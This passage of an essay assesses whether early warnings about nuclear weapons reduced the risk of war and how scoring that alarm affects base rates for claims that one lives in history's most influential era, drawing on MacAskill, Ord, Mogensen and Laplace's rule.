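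The public's horror may be shallower than this suggests. In a 2015 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Officials may feel the taboo more strongly than voters. Schelling thought it had spread even to Soviet leaders, who lost a war in Afghanistan without anyone, as far as he knew, discussing a nuclear strike. They had no free protest movement to worry about, so something other than public pressure must have restrained them.

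People who cite Schelling's argument often miss his statement that all the cases he had discussed involved possible use against a country without nuclear weapons. He credited the prospect of retaliation for restraint between the superpowers. The early warners mostly feared a war between great powers, and the taboo is a weaker explanation of why that war didn't happen. The taboo may still have helped indirectly. Many people believed that using even a small nuclear weapon would lead to the use of larger ones, and if they were right, restraint in Korea also made a general war less likely.

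### From fallout to a treaty

The historian Lawrence Wittner argued in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (three volumes, 1993–2003) that governments restrained themselves mainly because the public made them. He used declassified government files and the papers of peace groups. His clearest example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the Bikini test of March 1954. The radio operator of the Japanese fishing boat died that September. A petition that women in one district of Tokyo had helped to start eventually collected more than 30 million signatures. In 1957 Albert Schweitzer broadcast an appeal against the tests, and American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). In early 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists.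 By the end of that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing while they negotiated.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the protests revived. Researchers in St. Louis were finding radioactive strontium from fallout in children's baby teeth. That November, tens of thousands of American women demonstrated under the name Women Strike for Peace. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of the antinuclear group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and encouraged Kennedy to give his conciliatory speech of June 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. Cousins then helped organize public support for it, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

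Several officials confirmed that the pressure mattered. In 1958, as weapons scientists urged him to keep testing, Eisenhower said that world opinion was more powerful than the new bombs in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling with moving Kennedy toward a treaty.

The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious rival explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty. It had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev less than a year earlier, and both also worried about China's coming bomb. The protests probably explain why the two sides were negotiating about tests at all, and the crisis helps explain why they reached agreement when they did.

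It is much less clear that the treaty lowered the risk of war. The protesters' immediate worry was mostly fallout, which underground testing addressed without removing any warheads. The American military supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to about 31,000 in 1967, a period that includes the largest of the early protests. Once fallout was out of the news, many people also stopped worrying about war, so the treaty may have weakened the movement that produced it.

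But the partial test ban was the first important agreement between the superpowers on nuclear weapons, and it made the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to reach. It may also have strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Schelling thought that nearly 200 ratifications of a complete test ban would add to the revulsion against these weapons. He knew of no better argument for such a ban, although he had never heard anyone make it in the debate.

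Suppose the treaty cut the annual risk of nuclear war by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. This is a guess, and it seems generous. The formula then gives about a 6% chance that the treaty is the reason there has been no nuclear war since 1963. That chance would easily justify the trouble of signing it, but the treaty would still probably have made no difference to whether a war occurred.

### Deterrence, the decline of major war, and luck

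Waltz thought that nuclear weapons keep the peace almost by themselves. In a 1981 paper on the spread of the bomb, he argued that leaders in a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, while anybody can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Leaders don't need to be wise, well informed or peace-loving to be deterred. On this view the warnings were nearly superfluous, because the explosions had made the danger clear enough.

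Waltz's argument requires leaders to know what the weapons do, and the scientists who issued warnings were among those who explained it. But leaders had their own experts. Eisenhower received secret estimates of the damage. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, did not need the BBC to learn of the danger. In March 1954 he said in public that another world war would mean the end of world civilization, and his rivals in the party made him retract the statement.

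In his 1986 essay "The Long Peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave deterrence much of the credit, but not all. He thought it also helped that there were only two superpowers, which made their relationship simpler than Europe's alliances in 1914, and that the two had few economic ties. Spy satellites later made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Both governments also learned unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence. None of these things depended much on public alarm, although frightened voters may have made the rules easier to keep.

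If Mueller is right that developed countries were already giving up major war, even deterrence deserves little credit. But the decline in war may be partly due to chance. In a 2018 paper, the statistician Aaron Clauset compared the period since 1945 with earlier wars and found that it was not yet unusual enough to prove a change in the underlying rate of war. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to prove such a change. Historians who have studied the near misses also think luck played a part, for different reasons.

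How much credit the warnings can be given for preventing war depends on how dangerous the world would have been without them. In every case in the table, the warnings halve the annual risk.

| Annual risk without the warnings | Annual risk with them | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war, given the warnings | Chance that they made the difference, given that there was no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 19% | 81% |
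| 2% | 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

Someone who believes the danger was always tiny can't consistently give the warners much credit for the peace, however persuasive they were. The warners' admirers need the danger to have been high and the warnings to have reduced it a lot, and they can't infer either from the peace itself. I can also find no good reason to assume that the warnings halved the danger, rather than cutting it by a tenth or having no effect.

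### Warnings that added to the danger

The formula assumed that a warning never causes a war, but the early alarm sometimes pushed toward war. The most awkward example is Russell, who argued between 1945 and 1948 that the United States, then the only country with the bomb, should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 1947 he told Einstein that the only hope of peace lay in frightening Russia. For a time in the 1950s he denied having held such views, but he admitted it in a 1959 television interview. He said he had thought the Russians would give way, and he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

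The proposal followed fairly naturally from his forecast, since someone nearly sure of a terrible war later will accept the risk of a smaller one first. The threat looks reckless if the later war has only a 20% chance.

Russell's advice did not cause a war, because Washington did not take it. Other alarms did affect policy. In the late 1950s, officials, journalists and politicians, including Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles and might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. The United States turned out to be ahead, but by then the warnings had helped to justify a large American buildup. One of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba was to make up for Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles. If the nuclear alarm deserves credit for the test ban, it probably also deserves a small share of the blame for the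 Cuban crisis.

### How often early action has worked

If people who act early against a foreseen danger usually succeed, that would be some evidence that the nuclear warners did too. Two studies, both intended to help people preparing for advanced AI, examine closely related questions.

Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who later signed *The Franck Report*. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions, which nobody had separately checked. Szilard correctly foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In 1934 he secretly patented the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how this was meant to help, since a patent usually makes an invention more public. She concluded in her study that Szilard may have wanted either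 to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and that the patent did neither.

Szilard did better when he asked other physicists to keep their results secret. Many sensitive findings stayed out of the journals until Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to Grace, that paper led several powers to start weapons programs. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons. As in the imaginary crisis, he lowered a risk but probably didn't change the outcome.

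In 1939 Szilard and Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and the government set up a committee on uranium. Grace found no sign that the committee caused the American project to speed up later. That finding reduces both the credit the two men can claim for beating Germany to the bomb and their share of the blame for the arms race that followed.

The other study, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), examined 20 possible cases of people acting a decade or more ahead of a threat. A researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it out of 10, giving more points if people had acted early, with little scientific support and little chance to learn from mistakes. None was a clear example, though six seemed worth a closer look. Szilard, included for comparison, scored 7.2. Of the new cases, the effort against antibiotic resistance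 came closest, at 7.1. Alexander Fleming had warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons scored 6.1 and the year-2000 repairs 5.8. The hotline between Washington and Moscow scored 3.9, because governments set it up in response to a danger they already faced.

These scores measure foresight, so a high score doesn't mean the action worked. Szilard scored highest even though his patent achieved nothing and his secrecy campaign broke down. Neither study gives a success rate, so neither provides a starting probability that the nuclear warnings succeeded.

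The survey did find that people preparing for a disaster nearly always had more chances to learn along the way than the researcher had expected. Planners before Hurricane Katrina, for example, had earlier hurricanes to study. Governments seem to have learned about nuclear weapons in a similar way. Russell had called for agreements between the superpowers since 1945, and within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis the two governments had agreed to the hotline and the test ban.

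## What the verdict does to the base rate of decisive-era claims

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a well-known attempt to use people's poor record of judging their own times as evidence against the newest decisive-era claim. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he asked whether people who want to help distant generations should spend their money now or invest it for later use. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, which favors waiting, but spending now makes more sense if the present offers unusually good opportunities. He measured a time's influence by how much good a person with this aim could expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time, and he doubted that ours is the most influential.

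### What MacAskill counts as a mistake

MacAskill starts with a prior, the probability he would give the claim before seeing any evidence for it. He supposes a 0.01% chance that civilization lasts a trillion years, which makes the expected future at least a million centuries long. Only one century can be the most influential. He counts only the first tenth as candidates, because the last centuries have few people after them to affect and so are less likely to be the most influential. The prior for our own century is then 1 in 100,000. In a revised version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which became a book chapter in 2022, MacAskill asks instead whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, that prior is 1 in 100 million.

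Evidence can overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but we believe our eyes when we see it. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that someone who concludes that he lives at the most important moment in history should be just as suspicious of his own reasoning. People notice what is in front of them, those who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger, and people have a poor record of judging how important events are.

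The nuclear alarm would belong in that record if it was a mistake, but MacAskill does not call it one in his 2019 post. He writes that people often think new technologies are more dangerous than they are, and his examples are nuclear power, horse manure from carts, genetically modified organisms, the bicycle, the train and many modern drugs, but not nuclear weapons. In a footnote, he calls the examples "just anecdotes" and asks for a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. He mentions nuclear weapons elsewhere in the post, as a reason someone might give for thinking that the risk of extinction is unusually high. He also includes the Cold War among the times that may have been especially influential, but because it affected the balance between liberalism and communism.

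The chapter repeats that people have a poor record of judging whether their own era is decisive, and gives an older example of someone overrating his moment. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king followed the advice and by 221 BC had become the first emperor of a united China. Li Si may have been exaggerating, but nobody can check whether a later king would have failed. His claim is about as hard to score as Russell's warnings, which also depend on what would have happened otherwise.

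### One false alarm fewer

Suppose that people who live at the most influential time always have evidence that seems to show it, and that people in other centuries have such evidence a fraction f of the time. Then

P(most influential | evidence) = prior / [prior + f × (1 − prior)]

MacAskill sets f at 1%, or one misleading century in the last 10,000 years. He considers this conservative, given the birth of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the posterior is about 1 in 1,000. After weighing some general arguments on the other side, he puts his own estimate between 0.1% and 1%, which he says "feels very made-up and very unstable".

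Now suppose that five of the last hundred centuries were misleading, including the one with the nuclear alarm. The probability drops to about 1 in 5,000, or 0.020%. If a judge decides that the alarm raised by Russell and Snow was not a mistake and takes that century off the list, four misleading centuries remain and the probability rises to about 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%.

Rescoring other episodes wouldn't help much either. To get from that prior to a 10% probability, f would have to be about 1 in 11,000, and humans have existed for far fewer than 11,000 centuries.

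The judge may not be entitled to even the small increase. In this calculation, a century is misleading if it seemed to be the most influential ever but was not. The nuclear danger could have been real, or the warnings could have reduced it, without 1945 to 1963 being the most influential time ever. If that period was the most influential, there is no chance that our own century is, because only one time can be.

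The choice of prior affects the base rate far more than the verdict does. In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, objected that events such as extinction can happen only once, so they are more likely to fall in an early century than a late one. He suggested starting from Laplace's rule, the 1/(n + 2) formula that gives 1.2% after 81 years without nuclear war. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the first such event happens in this century. Ord prefers to count lives rather than years, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to roughly 5%.

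MacAskill replied that under this rule the first person ever born would have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. Ord said he would use the rule only where the future population is unknown or where an early event rules out later ones. He also admitted that the rule awkwardly implies a pivotal event should almost certainly have happened already. The two men were giving probabilities for different things, since a century can contain a pivotal event that nobody can influence.

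The table applies the formula to both men's priors anyway. The third row is for a reader who gives Ord's prior a 1 in 10 chance of being right and otherwise uses 1 in 100,000.

| Prior | Five misleading centuries in 100 | Four, without the nuclear one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.5% | 9% | 11% |
| 5% | 51% | 57% |

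The verdict on the nuclear alarm raises each figure by at most a quarter, whereas changing the prior can raise it by a factor of more than two million.

### A tally of hits and misses

The verdict matters more to someone who only counts how earlier claims turned out. Suppose a list has ten past decisive-era claims, including the nuclear alarm, and the other nine were wrong. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next claim is right is (h + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of claims on the list and h is the number that were right.

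| Nuclear alarm | Calculation | Chance that the next claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a miss | 1/12 | 8% |
| Counted as a hit | 2/12 | 17% |
| Left out | 1/11 | 9% |

Counting the nuclear alarm as a hit doubles the tally's result because it is the only hit on the list and a tally has no separate prior to limit the effect. In MacAskill's formula, past episodes affect only the rate of false alarms, and removing one false alarm out of five can't change that rate very much. The effect on the tally would also be smaller if the list had other hits. If three of the other nine claims had been right, the result would be 33% with the nuclear alarm as a miss and 42% with it as a hit.

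A judge who can't decide may take an average. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the alarm should count as a hit and an 80% chance that it should count as a miss, her average is 10%.

Even this method depends partly on a prior, because Laplace's rule gives 50% for an empty list and ten claims are too few to make that starting point irrelevant. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates close to zero and one. The formula then becomes (h + ½)/(n + 1), so ten misses give 4.5% instead of 8%. In proportion, that change is almost as large as the one from rescoring a single miss as a hit.

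### Decisive without a war

So far "hit" has meant only that a decisive-era claim was right. But the disagreement over the nuclear alarm is about whether war was coming, and MacAskill's definition of influence is about what people could have done. He imagines somebody in 1910 who knows what Hitler will do and could talk him out of politics, but chooses not to. That person counts as highly influential despite changing nothing.

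Suppose a campaign could have cut the chance of nuclear war in the 1950s from 10% to 9%, and a campaign of the same size today could cut the chance over the next ten years from 1% to 0.9%. If a war would do equal harm in either period, the 1950s were ten times as influential as the present with respect to nuclear war. Both decades would probably pass without a war, so nobody could tell from the absence of war which one was more influential.

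The period from 1945 to 1963 could therefore have been influential even though no nuclear war occurred. The absence of war is weak evidence that the danger was not enormous. People would have had little influence if the danger was tiny, because there was little to prevent, or if it was large but nobody could reduce it. If the warnings did help to prevent a war, which depends on disputed history, then people at the time had a great deal of influence and used it. In that case, the absence of war would support the decisive-era claim, even though it makes a prediction of war look wrong.

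A war would not have settled the question either. The table gives one way of sorting the possibilities.

| | Decisive era | Not a decisive era |
|---|---|---|
| War | Humanity dies out or never recovers, and people could have prevented it | The world recovers and the long-run future is much the same |
| No war | People could have greatly changed the long-run future, whether or not they did | The danger was tiny, or nobody could do much about it |

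Influence in MacAskill's sense also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. The nuclear warners knew much more about their situation, though scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the earth, only in the 1980s. MacAskill argues that influence has been rising for centuries because people have learned more and their morals have improved. If he is right, the 1950s were more influential than 1600 but less influential than today, and anyone who called 1955 the most influential time ever was wrong for a reason unrelated to whether a war followed.

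Other considerations favor the earlier period. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that the first people to work on a problem tend to achieve more per person than those who join later, citing the eradication of smallpox. When the seven scientists in Chicago wrote their memorandum in 1945, almost nobody else was working on how to control the bomb. MacAskill thinks the best argument for the importance of the present is fast economic and technological growth, which brings dangerous inventions sooner. The world economy grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it does now, so that argument applies to the years of the nuclear alarm at least as well as to ours.

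### When 1945 and today belong to one era

Much depends on how long a "time" is. The 2019 post mostly considers centuries, while the chapter asks about the people alive today. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who called the present the hinge of history, wrote about the next few centuries. Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, starts the period of high risk with nuclear weapons. According to Mogensen's summary in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Ord starts it there because the bomb made human-made threats to survival larger than natural ones for the first time.

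On Ord's dating, the early nuclear alarm and today's warnings are about the same period. Anyone who now says that we live in the decisive era is repeating Russell's claim with a longer deadline, so a judge can't use Russell's claim as a finished earlier case. It has to come off the list of ten, which gives the 9% in the table. Counting it as a miss would mean scoring a claim about several centuries after only 81 years. Ord's supporters also can't cite the nuclear age as an earlier decisive-era claim that came true.

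A longer era also has a higher prior. If each century has a prior chance of 1 in 100,000 of being the most influential, a period of three centuries has a prior chance of 3 in 100,000, which is still low.

The 81 years without nuclear war still count as evidence about the first part of the period, but only about nuclear danger. According to MacAskill, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Parfit said in a 2015 talk that human history might end soon in many ways, but "probably nuclear war isn't one of them". So Ord and Parfit both thought the era dangerous mostly for reasons the early warners did not give. If people can extend the era by replacing one danger with another, a skeptic may fairly ask what would make them abandon the view. Defenders of the view could answer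 by saying when the era ends and what the world would look like if nothing decisive had happened in it. Parfit's "next few centuries" at least sets a deadline, but one too distant for anyone now alive to check.

Making the era longer does not help the early claims with short deadlines. Russell was right that the chance to put the bomb under an international authority would pass within a few years, but he seems to have been wrong that everything depended on it, because people have had the 77 years since the first Soviet test to reduce the danger by other means.

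A long era is also less useful to MacAskill's donor. He points out that she has a reason to save whether the most influential time is one century or a thousand years away. If the decisive era lasts three centuries, she might still do best to wait for the middle of it.

### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford, objects that MacAskill argued against a claim that people like Parfit do not make. The claim in the chapter is that we are among the most influential people ever in a civilization that will one day spread to the stars. If we knew this, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing its extinction would not be urgent. But Parfit called our time the hinge of history because survival is in doubt.

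The obvious repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is enormous, which leaves room for an early end but changes the prior. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If everyone has an equal chance of being among the million most influential of them, the prior is the average of 1/N over the possible futures. This can be very different from 1 divided by the average of N.

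In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow. With N counted in millions of people, the average of N is about a million trillion, and 1 divided by that is about one in a million trillion. But the correct prior is the average of 1/N, and the 10% chance of an early end contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 to it, or about 1 in 77,000. The correct prior is therefore more than ten trillion times as large as 1 divided by the average of N.

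The same calculation works for 1955, when about 2.8 billion people were alive. Anyone who thought there was a 10% chance that those people would be the last generation should have started with a prior of about 1 in 28,000. The more seriously people took the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the less absurd a decisive-era claim should have seemed to them before they examined the evidence for it.

MacAskill gave a partial answer in a March 2020 note added to the 2019 post. He explained that his prior assumes a given length for civilization, and that he was interested in the combined claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future. Almost all of Mogensen's extra probability comes from short futures, and a commenter had made a similar complaint about Ord's prior. The objection seems less damaging than it sounds, because when survival is in doubt, people are deciding how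 long the future will be. But the correction doesn't make the claim likely. With a prior of 1 in 77,000 and five misleading centuries in a hundred, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 3,900.

Mogensen also doubts that MacAskill has shown influence to be rising, because the definition of influence is too vague. It covers direct spending but not investment, and Mogensen can find no clear principle for telling the two apart. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. This matters for the nuclear case because the scientists who founded Pugwash after the Manifesto were both recruiting people to a cause and trying to change policy directly, so it is hard to say how much of their work should count toward the influence of the 1950s.

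It is also unclear whose beliefs a judge should use. MacAskill says we should rate past people's options by our own probabilities, but he also rates those people as less influential because they were ignorant and had bad morals. Ignorance and bad morals make people less likely to choose the best option, but they don't remove it. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good as they saw it, and then judging the result by our own standards. By that test, Russell does not look very influential in 1947, when his plan for peace was to threaten the Soviet Union with war.

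### What belongs on the list

The way cases are counted can change a base rate more than the verdict on any one case does. One way Freitas-Groff estimated a starting probability for the danger from advanced AI, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, was to pick out from a timeline of historic inventions those that seemed capable of causing something like extinction. None had done so. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next such invention causes extinction within ten years was 4.5% when Freitas-Groff counted broad categories of invention and 0.5% when he counted each invention separately. Those figures correspond to ten categories and about ninety inventions. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than eight, though both use the same history.

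The nuclear alarm is just as easy to split into separate entries. There were eight well-known warnings from *The Franck Report* to Snow's speech, counting three by Russell. Replacing the one nuclear entry in the list of ten claims with all eight gives 1/19, or 5%, if they are scored as misses and 9/19, or 47%, if they are scored as hits. This gives the nuclear verdict far too much weight. The warners were all watching the same two superpowers, and if war had come in 1962, most of their warnings would have looked right on the same day. Many warnings about one danger are close to a single observation, so they should share one entry. A forecast of a different event, such as Kennedy's about the number of nuclear states, can have its own entry, but it belongs on a list of forecasts about the spread of the bomb.

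People who compile lists of past alarms often start by looking for failures. In 1675, for example, Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses because he thought people were spreading sedition in them, and the episode is now a favorite example of a foolish panic. Someone looking for ten failed alarms will find them whether 20% or 80% of all alarms are justified, so the ten examples give no information about how often alarms are justified.

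Such a list also leaves out the dangers that people ignored. In the 1920s several doctors warned that lead in gasoline would poison the public, and companies went on selling it for decades. That warning belongs on a list of warnings as a hit. A danger that surprises nearly everybody has no warning to list. It is still evidence of how well people judge danger, which MacAskill wanted somebody to study, but it can't be used to measure how often warnings are right.

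Lists of failed prophets also tend to leave out decisive-era claims that have held up well. John Adams, later the second US president, wrote that the institutions then taking shape in America "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", so it was of the utmost importance that they begin right. MacAskill quotes him as a possible exception to the rule that people at influential times did not know it. A fair list would include Adams. To avoid choosing claims by outcome, its compiler could take a fixed body of writing, such as one parliament's speeches over two centuries, and record every claim that the age was decisive before checking how any turned out.

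### A coding scheme

For each claim, a coder needs to record the event, deadline, condition, action taken, and status. The event is whatever would make the claim true, described specifically enough for a second coder to check. The deadline and condition should come from the original text, or be recorded as "none" if the text gives none. The action taken is what people did about the danger, without any judgment about whether it worked. The status is right, wrong, void if the condition was not met, or open if the outcome is still undecided.

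| Claim | Event | Deadline | Condition | Action taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early nuclear alarm: war | A nuclear war | None in most of the warnings | Nations do not change course | Hotline and test ban, 1963; treaty against the spread of the bomb, 1968; large cuts in arsenals since the 1980s; no international control | Open |
| Early nuclear alarm: decisive era | People then alive settle humanity's long-run future | None for the outcome; in Russell's first version, a few years in which to act | None | The same | Open |
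| Li Si, third century BC | No later ruler can unite China | None | Qin does not attack at once | Qin conquered its rivals by 221 BC | Void |
| John Adams | American institutions last, and early mistakes in them last too | Thousands of years | None | The states ratified the Constitution | Open |

The nuclear alarm needs two rows because it contained two claims. Only the decisive-era row belongs on the list used to calculate a base rate for decisive-era claims, while the war row belongs with other forecasts of war. Dated forecasts such as Snow's, or Russell's three-way forecast of 1950, can have their own rows and marks under the nuclear heading, as long as the whole group counts only once in a tally.

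Strict coding leaves few usable cases. None of the three decisive-era claims in the table can go into Laplace's formula, because none is clearly right or wrong. If three claims out of ten had failed and the other seven were void or open, the formula would give the next claim a 20% chance of being right, compared with 8% if all ten had failed. The estimate would be higher only because fewer cases keep it closer to the 50% that the formula gives with no cases, not because the next claim had become more plausible. Anyone who publishes a base rate for decisive-era claims should therefore say how many settled cases went into it.
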